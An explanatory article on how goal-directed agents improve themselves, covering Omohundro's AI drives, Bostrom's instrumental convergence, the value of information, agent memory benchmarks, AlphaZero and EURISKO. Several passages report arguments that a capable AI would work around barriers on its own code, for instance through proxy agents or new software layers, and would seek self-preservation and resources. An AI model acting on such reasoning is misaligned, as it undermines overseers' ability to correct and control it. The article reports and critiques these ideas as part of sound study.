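# How a goal-directed agent can improve its future decisions: memory, learning, better thinking and resources

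## What counts as self-improvement, and why would a goal call for it?

Self-improvement is any action whose main benefit is to make a goal-directed agent, or a successor that continues its work, better at achieving its goal later. A student who learns to type before starting a thesis improves herself in this sense, and so does a program that rewrites its own search procedure before working through a long list of problems. Economists study much of this as investment, which means giving up some output now for more later. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have also worried that a machine with an ordinary goal might start improving itself without being asked.

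### Agents, actions and successors

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about some outcome. A chess program that looks several moves ahead and picks the most promising one fits this definition, but a thermostat doesn't, because it predicts nothing. The definition applies regardless of what the system is made of. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system in much the same way and adds that neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all face the same pressures once they have a goal.

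One example of an agent is a person or program that plans how to load a lorry. Each working day, about 250 times a year, it gets a new list of crates and has to find a loading order that fits them all in without crushing any. Working out today's plan is a direct action, meaning one that serves the goal itself. Spending an afternoon studying last month's breakages is self-improvement, because it helps only through the plans the agent makes afterwards. The agent has improved if it can make equally good plans in less time, or better plans in the same time.

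The planner is also a bounded agent, with limited time, memory and computation, so it cannot work out the best action exactly. Twenty crates can be loaded into a lorry in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and a computer checking a billion orders a second would take about 77 years to try them all. In a November 2007 talk, *Self-Improving AI: Designing 2030*, Omohundro said that AI would be trivial without such limits, since a machine could interpret a photograph by trying every possible input to a graphics program until one reproduced the picture. Most self-improvement is useful because of these limits. An agent with unlimited computation would gain nothing from practice or a cleverer method, though it could still gain from learning a fact it lacked, such as which crates hold glass, or from having a bigger lorry.

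A successor is whatever carries on the agent's work after a change, whether that is its updated self, a copy, or a new system that it builds. The planner with a new method is a successor of the old planner, and so is a loading program that the planner writes and leaves in charge. The definition has to be this wide because an agent can often get the same benefit by changing itself or by building another system. Omohundro imagines designers who give a system an aversion to altering its own code, to stop it from improving itself. The system might then build proxy agents to run the altered computations for it, and a narrower definition would miss that case.

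### Five routes

The planner can improve its later decisions in five ways, or routes, which differ in what they change.

An agent can use memory to change what it knows. For example, if it writes down which crates arrived crushed, it can decide tomorrow by the same rules but with more facts.

Practice can improve the planner's rules. After fifty loads, the planner may have learned to put heavy crates in first and glass in last. This is a heuristic, a rule that gives a usable answer without full calculation. Two planners with identical notes can still have different rules, and the one with the better rules will make better decisions from those notes.

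The planner can also think longer, spending an hour on Tuesday's difficult load instead of ten minutes. It may be no different on Wednesday. The extra time benefits only the decision it makes at the end of that hour, so thinking longer is a borderline case of self-improvement.

Redesign changes the agent's thinking procedure. For example, a planner that used to try one arrangement after another until something fitted might now divide the lorry into zones and fill each separately. Learning gave the planner a better rule about crates, whereas this redesign changes how it searches for a plan. A deeper redesign could also change how it learns and when it stops thinking.

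The agent can also acquire more outside resources, such as money, machine time, tools and other people's labour. If it buys a faster computer, for example, its notes, rules and procedure stay the same, but it has more computing power to run them with.

A single object can fit several of these categories. A blank notebook that the planner buys is a resource. Once it contains records of breakages, it is also memory. If the planner writes "glass last" on one page, that page holds a learned rule, and a ten-step checklist on the next page is a procedure. Similarly, a faster computer allows extra thinking when the planner uses it to examine more arrangements. It is therefore safer to sort a change by what it does for later decisions than by the kind of object involved.

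### From having a goal to improving oneself

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. His inference is only about ability, since a machine that could design a better one but never did would still fit his definition.

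*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all AIs will tend towards self-knowledge and self-improvement. It considers a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses those it believes most likely to meet its goals. Such a system can change its own software or physical structure. Some changes would do serious damage, but others would let it reach its goals more effectively. Because a lasting improvement helps over the system's entire future, while an ordinary action helps once, the system will rank such improvements very high and put effort into finding and making them. If it lacks a good model of itself, it also has reason to build one, because it has to tell useful changes from ruinous ones.

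These steps apply whatever the agent's goal is, but the value of an improvement depends heavily on how long the agent will use it. Suppose rebuilding the loading method takes the planner 20 hours and saves ten minutes on every later load. The planner breaks even after 120 loads, and over a year of 250 loads it saves nearly 42 hours. If the firm closes after 60 loads, the planner has used 20 hours to save ten. In general, a change that takes effort worth *c* and gains *g* on each of *N* later decisions is worth *Ng − c*. Omohundro writes of changes that last forever, which in effect makes *N* very large. That suits an agent that will face the same kind of problem indefinitely, but it overstates the case for one whose work is nearly done or whose crates will soon come in different shapes.

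Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. A designer could in principle cancel them, but Omohundro doubts that this would work for long. In his talk on the paper, he argues that a capable system would treat a barrier around its own code as a problem to solve, for instance by making its changes in a new layer of software on top of the protected code. He calls the attempt to keep such systems from improving themselves hopeless and compares self-improvement to a force of nature, citing the eight-billion-dollar industry that serves people who want to improve themselves. That industry is evidence about people, and a system would work around a barrier only if it already ranked the change highly and had the skill to get past it. The argument was supposed to establish whether a given system would reach that point.

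In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) started with systems that already improve themselves and derived four drives from that: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In the 2008 paper, he assumed only that a system has a goal and derived self-improvement itself from that. He had very capable systems in mind. In the November 2007 talk, he describes a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own program, its hardware and the logic it reasons with, and can change every aspect of itself. A planner with a notebook is far less capable, but the reasoning about lasting benefits also applies to it, and more easily, because taking notes doesn't require a model of one's own program.

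### Instrumental goals instead of drives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps the agent get what it ultimately wants, as a person may want a driving licence to get a job. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" is that certain instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

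The thesis claims that these things are useful for most purposes and that many agents will pursue them. The second claim needs more support than the first provides. Bostrom provides part of that support by arguing that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would be useful to them. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He therefore concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence, which would reason about means far better than any human. The thesis gives less reason to expect a less capable agent to pursue these things. The lorry planner, for example, might go years without considering a better method, even though it would benefit from one.

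Bostrom sorts the convergent goals into five categories, three of which cover all the routes to self-improvement. Cognitive enhancement includes gains in rationality and intelligence as well as many kinds of information, so the planner's notes and practice belong there. Technological perfection includes more efficient algorithms that run a software agent's mental functions faster on the same hardware, and the rebuilt loading method is close to this. Resource acquisition is the third category. The other two, self-preservation and keeping one's final goals, concern whether the agent will still exist to use the improvement and what it will use it for. Bostrom attaches conditions to cognitive enhancement in particular, and says an agent may prefer less knowledge and intelligence if gaining more would mean giving up too much.

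Bostrom also objects to the word "drive", because it suggests a felt pull that a person's willpower may or may not resist. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims, and nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. Omohundro's own definition includes no such pull, and Bostrom grants that the underlying idea is the same. Still, the word affects what one should expect to observe. An urge to improve would persist even after improvement stopped helping, whereas an instrumental goal would disappear. An agent that rebuilds its method with 250 loads ahead and leaves it alone with 60 ahead is therefore behaving as the thesis predicts. The thesis does not predict which improvement an agent will choose, and Bostrom warns that a very intelligent agent may pursue a predictable instrumental goal by means that no human observer had thought of.

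### Updates to a model or its scaffold

Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about hypothetical machines. Engineers now build agents that do change themselves, and Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, survey the methods. Their agents run on a foundation model, a large neural network with very broad training; language models are the most familiar kind. Such a model keeps no record of past work by itself, so engineers place it in a scaffold, the prompts, memory, tools and control code that make it an agent. The survey writes the agent's configuration at time *t* as

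Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts *p*, memory *m*, tools *T* and control logic *g*. Self-improvement is then an update from one configuration to the next. In slightly shortened form:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; Eₜ).

Eₜ is a learning signal that the agent generates by working on a set of tasks. It can consist of outcomes, the agent's criticisms of its own work, or edits it proposes. The operator U turns this signal into a lasting change, either to the model θ while the scaffold Σ stays fixed, or to the scaffold while the model stays fixed. According to Ren and colleagues, model updates are slow and resource-intensive and have stable, global effects, while scaffold updates are usually quicker and easier to reverse.

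Suppose a language model now plans the lorry's loads. Adding an entry to its file of breakages changes *m*, and further training on its own successful plans changes θ. Writing itself a packing program changes *T*, and rewriting the code that decides when to check a plan changes *g*. An extra hour of reasoning about Tuesday's load changes none of these. Ren and colleagues assign such reasoning to a temporary state, which the agent normally discards after the task, and they count only durable changes as self-improvement. The formula also omits the faster computer, because it has a symbol for external tools but none for money, hardware or computing power. It therefore can't distinguish two agents with the same configuration and very different budgets.

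The boundaries are also blurred in the survey. Ren and colleagues treat a skill as an update that the agent keeps and can reuse, whether it is stored as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, control code or a change in the parameters. So the five routes do not correspond one to one with the symbols.

A larger difference from Omohundro is that the agent need not have chosen the update or foreseen any benefit from it. The operator U requires a signal from the agent's own behaviour, but an engineer can collect the agent's attempts and run the training. The equation by itself also doesn't require Aₜ₊₁ to perform better than Aₜ. If a system does improve through such a loop, that is good evidence that the method works, but very little evidence that the system pursued the improvement because of its goal.

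### Finding a route, and paying for it

An agent may not make a change that would help it. One reason is that it may never find the change. To find it, the agent has to treat its own planning method as something it could alter, and predict what would happen if it did. For example, a crate-loading program that can consider only where to put crates will never weigh a new method against another hour of loading, however many loads lie ahead.

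The agent also has to consider whether the route is worth the time and risk. It loads nothing during the 20 hours it spends on a new method. The method may have a fault that shows up only after weeks of crushed crates, and a successor might pursue a different goal from the agent's. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the classic argument on the basis of dangers like these. Salib argues that whether an AI would seek to improve itself depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: the ability to self-improve, the ability to understand the risk from misaligned AI (AI with goals other than the intended ones), and the ability to align an improved AI, which means giving it the intended goals. An AI with the first two abilities but not the third could build a more capable successor, but would have a reason, from its own point of view, not to.

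## What does an agent gain by keeping a memory?

An agent with a memory can learn something once and use it in many later decisions. Decision theorists measure the improvement to each decision by the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information rather than without it.

### What a single fact is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which yields 10 in the good case and nothing in the bad case, and option B, which yields 5 in either case. The good case has a probability of 0.6. If the agent chooses now, it takes A, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If it knew which case held, it would take A in the good case and B in the bad one, and would average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so knowing is worth 2. The whole gain comes from the bad case, where the agent switches from A to B because of the information, and information that could not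 change the choice would be worth nothing.

To put this generally, let sᵢ be the possible states of the world, u(a, sᵢ) the payoff of act *a* in state sᵢ, and eₖ the possible results of an observation. The value of the information is

V = Σₖ P(eₖ) maxₐ Σᵢ P(sᵢ | eₖ) u(a, sᵢ) − maxₐ Σᵢ P(sᵢ) u(a, sᵢ).

In the first term, the agent finds the best act for each possible result and then averages over the results. In the second, it picks one act using only what it already believes.

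In 1967 I. J. Good, the statistician who had described the ultraintelligent machine two years earlier, proved that V is never negative if the observation is free. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof step by step. Write g(k, a) for Σᵢ P(sᵢ) P(eₖ | sᵢ) u(a, sᵢ), which is the part of act *a*'s expected payoff that comes from the cases where the result is eₖ. By Bayes's theorem, the formula becomes

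V = Σₖ maxₐ g(k, a) − maxₐ Σₖ g(k, a).

An agent that chooses after seeing the result could still take the same act every time and get exactly the second term, so the first term is at least as large. It is larger unless one act is best whatever the result, because the agent can match its act to the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can pick the best tax regime for each American state separately. Its total can't be lower than under the best single regime for the whole country.

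Ayer asked about evidence that a person already has, but the proof is about gathering more. Good replied, as Torsell reports, that existing evidence is a kind of record and that consulting a record is itself an observation. The theorem therefore applies directly to memory. If reading its notes uses no time or other resources, an ideal agent never expects to do worse by reading them. The notes don't have to be conclusive, because *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making anything certain, such as a smudged entry about a broken crate.

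### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about the payoff an agent expects given its own beliefs, so a free tip can still mislead it. The proof also needs several assumptions, and Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives examples of how some of them fail.

The observation has to be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that it uses no money or time and doesn't make the agent miss other opportunities. It also mustn't change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which the comedian Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry.

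The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditionalisation and then take the act with the highest expected payoff. Conditionalisation means that its new probability for each state is its old probability for that state given the result. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has good reason to refuse the experiment, and so does a compulsive loser, who updates correctly but then picks the worst act.

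Ahmed and Salow question a less obvious assumption, that the agent can tell exactly which result it has received. In their example, an observer glances at an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions, and can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand points at 53, the observer can't rule out 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. Wherever the hand points, the observer therefore leans towards the wrong answer about whether its position is odd or even. Someone deciding whether to bet on odd or even would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow grant that philosophers disagree about whether evidence works this way.

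Whether the theorem holds also depends on the decision theory. Skyrms shows that it fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news would be that the agent was going to take it. He argues that it holds under causal decision theory, which counts only what the act would cause. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes this with a case in which a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she predicts a person will take. If she is right, a person who chooses without further evidence gets the dollar. A person who first reads a note that is 90% likely to name the box with the dollar will follow the note, and can expect only $0.90. Such cases require someone who predicts the agent's choice, so they matter little to a lorry planner with a notebook.

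### When a record makes a test worth buying

Suppose the agent choosing between A and B can find out which case holds only by buying a test for 6. The test isn't worth buying for one decision, because the information is worth only 2. But suppose the agent faces the same choice 20 times, with the same case holding throughout. If it records the result, it pays 6 once and gains 20 × 2 = 40, breaking even after three uses. An agent with no memory would have to buy the test again each time, so it would never buy it. Memory therefore changes which information is worth buying, as well as preserving information the agent already has.

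The earlier formula *Ng − c* becomes *Nv − c* here, where *v* is the value of the information per decision and *c* is the price of the test. In 1931, decades before Good's proof, the philosopher Janina Hosiasson compared better- and worse-informed bettors over a series of bets. Her paper is the neglected forerunner that Torsell's title refers to.

The example assumes that the agent can't learn from its own payoffs as it goes, for instance because they all arrive at the end. If it could see each payoff immediately, it would take A the first time, as it would have done anyway, and write down whether it got 10 or nothing. It would then expect 6 + 19 × 8 = 158 over the 20 decisions, compared with 154 if it bought the test and 120 if it did neither, so it would do better without the test. The lorry planner is often in this position, because it can learn from breakages which loads were bad, provided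 it keeps a record of them.

The record is also useful only while the situation it describes stays the same. If a supplier changes its packaging, last month's notes on which crates are fragile may be useless.

### Memory within one task

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long task, the scaffold determines what stays in that window. Two comparisons of different ways to do this used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions.

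OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games. The official harness, the software that runs the model through the test, discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see past moves and brief notes on them, and it scored 13.3%. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a history that has grown too long. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own product. It also gave no separate score for each change, so either one could account for most of the gain.

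*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a larger gap. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra chose which notes to carry forward during a game. It scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, for $26,098. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. With that harness, the model scored 98.6% at the same setting, for $17,332. The widely reported 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness at a lower reasoning setting, at which the model scored 54.8% on the Standard harness.

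Because the model, games and reasoning setting were the same, the comparison is strong evidence that how a scaffold preserves earlier work can greatly affect the result. It doesn't measure the benefit of having a memory over having none, because Astra could keep notes on both harnesses. It also can't separate the effect of preserved reasoning from that of compaction. Some of the gap may come from Astra being used to having its reasoning preserved, since OpenAI trains its models in conversations that retain it. The comparison covers only memory within a game, so it gives no evidence that playing nine games would make Astra better at the tenth.

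Memory also seems to save work, a benefit that the formula for V leaves out. The Provider Adapter harness was cheaper at every reasoning setting, and it used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) on the combinations of game and setting that both harnesses solved. An agent that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again, so a memory can be worth keeping even when it doesn't change the final choice.

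### Notes carried from one task to the next

An agent needs a more elaborate memory to carry lessons between tasks. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) built one that adds advice to the model's prompt without changing its parameters.

After a task, the system has a language model read the full record of what the agent thought and did, trace successes and failures to the decisions behind them, and write tips based on those decisions. For example, an agent that emptied a shopping cart one item at a time gets a tip to use the single command that empties it. The system can also split a task into stages, such as logging in or retrieving data, and write two to four tips for each, so that a lesson about logging in to Spotify can help with another app.

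The system then strips out names, email addresses and other particulars and groups tips whose descriptions are similar in meaning. Another call to a language model merges the duplicates within each group, removes redundant tips and settles contradictions, usually in favour of tips from successful runs.

The system stores each tip with a numerical representation of its meaning and with labels such as the app and the type of task. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the tips whose descriptions are closest in meaning to it, typically no more than five to ten, and puts them in the prompt. A language model can choose the tips instead, which takes an extra call but can find matches that a similarity score misses.

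Fang and colleagues tested the system on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in apps such as Spotify and Venmo. On tasks held out from the memory, the system raised scenario goal completion, the share of scenarios in which the agent met the goal, by up to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the configuration. On complex tasks the gain was 28.5 points, a relative increase of 149%, which implies a rise from about 19% to about 48%.

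Two earlier systems also showed gains on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory summarises step-by-step routines from successful tasks and places all of them in the agent's prompt. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it raised the success rate from 32.7% to 36.3%. ReasoningBank writes more general insights from both successes and failures, and retrieves only the most relevant ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised the rate from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of the tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both sets of figures, then checks whether the gains hold up.

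### When memory makes an agent worse

Ye and colleagues reran both methods with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a better scaffold. Besides WebArena, they used VisualWebArena, whose 910 tasks also require the agent to interpret images, and SCUBA, which has 267 tasks in customer-management software. They ran each setting three times, while earlier work had usually reported a single run. They also gave the memory-writing step the true outcome of each task instead of relying on another language model's judgment, as earlier work had.

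The new agent completed 54.8% of WebArena tasks without a memory, more than either older agent completed with a memory. ReasoningBank raised this to 56.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and Agent Workflow Memory lowered it to 54.1%. On SCUBA, ReasoningBank raised the agent's score by 1.4 points and Agent Workflow Memory lowered it by 1.7.

They then shuffled the tasks. The benchmarks' default order tends to put easy tasks first. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the success rate without memory started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about the 150th task. The agent without memory treats each task separately, so shuffling doesn't affect it. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

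| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |

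On shuffled WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank averaged about 4.5 points below the agent without memory. On VisualWebArena, it scored slightly above the agent without memory in every task order, so shuffling doesn't always do harm.

Memory also made results less predictable. The standard deviation across runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, and by more than half in 11 of them. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread in any one comparison, but the pattern across all 24 is stronger evidence. Most of these results come from one model doing web tasks, though Ye and colleagues report that smaller tests with two other models, a file-based memory and a different benchmark gave broadly similar results.

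Good's theorem is only about expected payoff, so it allows a greater spread between runs. Even an ideal agent's score could depend on task order, since a lesson learned early helps with more tasks. But an ideal agent with free notes would never expect to score below the same agent without them, so the fall below 54.8% means that at least one of the theorem's assumptions failed.

Ye and colleagues read a sample of ReasoningBank's notes to find the reason. Many contained advice to use an API (a direct connection between programs), although the agent could only use a browser. Others contained advice to ask the user for confirmation, which the test did not allow, and an agent that followed it could wait until time ran out. In one task, a user with a jaw-clenching problem asked to see something that might help. The intended answer was a product from the shop, such as a mouth guard, but the agent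 recommended seeing a dentist. The agent knew that it had failed but misidentified the cause, and it wrote a note about gathering patient details before giving medical guidance.

One wrong lesson carried over into later tasks. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the memory recorded it as a good method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent retrieved the method afterwards. This may explain part of the variation between runs, since whether a website loads is largely luck.

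Lessons like these violate the assumption that the agent updates properly. Suppose that in the choice between A and B, the record is wrong with probability ε. An ideal agent that knows ε weights the record accordingly and gets at least 6 on average. An agent that always trusts the record gets 8 − 5ε on average, which is less than 6 if more than 40% of records are wrong. Skyrms describes a similar problem with Ulysses, who expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe. He had good reason not to listen, since he didn't trust what he would come to believe.

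Ye and colleagues recovered part of the loss by giving the memory-writing step the scoring rubrics and the web page's error messages, and by instructing it not to record API solutions or requests for confirmation. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% on the first shuffle and by 1.1 points on the second. Both scores remained below the 54.8% of the agent without memory. A deployed agent would seldom have a scoring rubric to learn from.

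Poor retrieval can do harm even when every note is correct. Fang and colleagues warn that if the similarity threshold is too low, an agent updating a calendar may receive tips about booking flights. If it is too high, the agent may miss advice on the same task because the wording differs. An ideal agent would ignore the flight tips and lose nothing. But language-model agents tend to follow the experiences they retrieve, so an irrelevant tip can lead them to choose a worse act, contrary to the assumption that they choose the best one. An agent that misses a relevant tip fails to update on something it has already learned. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos that lists forgetting and taking signals at face value among the ways Good's theorem can fail.

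Condensing also loses detail. If the lorry planner shortens "this supplier's glass broke under pumps in July" to "glass breaks under pumps", it can no longer tell whether the problem was the glass or that supplier's packing. A vaguer record is usually just less useful, but it becomes harmful when the agent mistakes it for a precise one. One result on SCUBA suggests that the loss matters in practice. Ye and colleagues also tested Synapse, which gives the agent past trajectories as examples instead of summarised advice. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks with Synapse, 31.1% with ReasoningBank and 29.7% with no memory. The methods differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to condensing alone.

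Finally, using a memory takes money and space in the context window. The financial cost can be small. One run through WebArena without memory cost Ye and colleagues about $25, and they expected memory to add little. Space in the context window is scarcer, and OpenAI notes that a fuller window can slightly impair a model's performance. If each use of a record takes resources worth *r*, the record's total gain is *N(v − r) − c*. In the example of the test, an *r* of 0.5 moves the break-even point from three uses to four. If *r* is more than 2, each use is a net loss, and the agent does better to delete the record.

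## How does an agent learn better rules for deciding?

An agent with excellent notes can still decide badly, because it also needs a rule that turns its notes into an action. If *x* is today's problem, *m* is the agent's memory and *f* is its rule, the action is

a = f(x, m).

Memory improves *m*, and learning improves *f*. The lorry planner stores a fact when it writes down that one supplier's crates hold glass. If it then starts loading glass last, it has changed its rule, and the new rule also helps with suppliers it has never dealt with.

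Good's theorem guarantees nothing about *f*, because it assumes an ideal agent with a fixed decision rule. A bounded agent has to use a rule that needs less computation, and switching from one such rule to another can make its decisions worse.

### Why a bounded agent needs heuristics

Suppose that of the planner's twenty crates, eight are heavy, seven are ordinary and five hold glass. A planner that follows the heuristic "heavy first, glass last" has only 8! × 7! × 5!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁰, orders to consider. The computer that would have needed 77 years to try every order can try these in about 24 seconds. But the planner may miss the best order, for example if one of the glass crates has a steel frame and belongs at the bottom.

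The planner can get such a heuristic from its own slow thinking. It might spend a week trying out arrangements for fifty old loads and then look for what the best ones have in common. Afterwards it can start each new load from the kind of plan that a week's search would find. Since it no longer has to work out where the glass goes, it can spend its hour on a harder question, such as which crates to leave near the doors, and what it learns can become another heuristic.

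### Expert iteration in AlphaZero

Anthony, Tian and Barber named this cycle expert iteration in 2017. Its best-known example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go without using any human games.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position *s* and outputs a probability p(a) for each legal move, to propose moves, and a value *v* between −1 and 1, to predict who will win. The network starts with random parameters, so neither output is useful at first.

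Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play forward from the current position. At every step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here N(s, a) counts the simulations that have already tried the move, N(s) is the total for the position, Q is the average value those simulations found, and *c* sets how much the program explores. The term with p(a) favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so Q gradually outweighs the network's rating. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average for each move along the path.

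Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to capturing a pawn and 5% to a quiet king move. The simulations show that the capture loses the queen three moves later, so the search shifts to other moves, and the king move ends up with 600 of the 800 simulations, a share π(a) of 75%. The program chooses its move according to these shares and plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result *z* of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

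Training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a),

together with a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term moves the predicted value towards the actual result. The other term moves the proposal towards the shares from the search, so in a similar position the network will favour the king move before any search begins. The next search starts from better proposals and values, wastes fewer simulations on bad moves, and gives the network a better example to imitate.

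To measure how much the network had learned from search, DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, a Go program with nearly the same training loop, with and without search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the full program scored 5,185 and its network alone scored 3,055. An earlier AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui scored 3,144 with search. Training had therefore made the network alone almost as strong as a search program that could beat a professional, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

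### The game result as a check

The network's estimate *v* is trained to match the results of finished games, which the network doesn't decide. If it overvalued knights, losing with many of them would lower the value it gives them. If it learned only from its own estimates, the search would steer towards positions with knights, training would copy the search, and nothing would correct the error. The rules of the game provide a similar check during the search, because the program uses them to work out exactly which positions each move leads to and which ones are checkmate.

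Language models can use a similar loop on problems with known answers. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes STaR, a method in which a model attempts such problems and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The known answer does the same job as *z*, but less thoroughly, because the model also trains on any faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

Most questions come without an answer key, but a model can still train on the answer it gives most often, or on answers that it rates highly itself. Suppose it gets a question right 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 50% of the time. Training on its most common answer will make that mistake more frequent. On questions where the right answer is already the most common one, the same training makes the right answer more frequent. The model therefore becomes more consistent, but not necessarily more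 accurate. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, argue that the model's existing ability to judge answers limits all such methods. Liu and van der Schaar cite evidence that self-training loses its effect as a model's skill at solving tasks outgrows its skill at checking the solutions.

### EURISKO and the Traveller contests

AlphaZero learns better moves, but people wrote its learning procedure. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to get a program to improve its own learning procedure too.

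Lenat started with AM, the Automated Mathematician, which had 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics. One heuristic was to create a more general version of any concept with few examples. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) recounts that AM reached arithmetic and prime numbers but found little more of value after about 200 discoveries. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets didn't suit the number theory AM had moved on to. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the share of good concepts rose slightly.

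Lenat built his next program, EURISKO, to find new heuristics itself. It stored each heuristic as a record with labelled slots, the same format it used for any other concept (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983). One slot, Worth, held a score from 0 to 1000. Because heuristics were concepts, the program could apply its heuristics to them too.

For example, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic was to generalise anything that often succeeds. EURISKO therefore made a copy of H12 in which an "and" between the conditions became an "or". The copy's conditions were met much more often, but it never proved useful more often, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of them were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each only some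 chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. The rule against replacing "and" with "or" became permanent, as did a variant of one of the others.

EURISKO's most famous success came in Traveller, a war game whose players design a space fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship had about 50 parameters, a fleet could have up to 100 ships, and the rules ran to more than 100 pages. Lenat, who had never played, entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave the program a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO then fought about 10,000 simulated battles, by Johnson's count.

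After each battle, the program listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules that would each explain why the winner's design was better. It tested these rules against records of past battles. If more than one fit the records, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and had them fight. One resulting heuristic was that the right choice is nearly always near an extreme but not at it.

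EURISKO won the national tournament in July 1981 with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost five. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons couldn't hit. The program had found that design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet and round after round of fire missed it.

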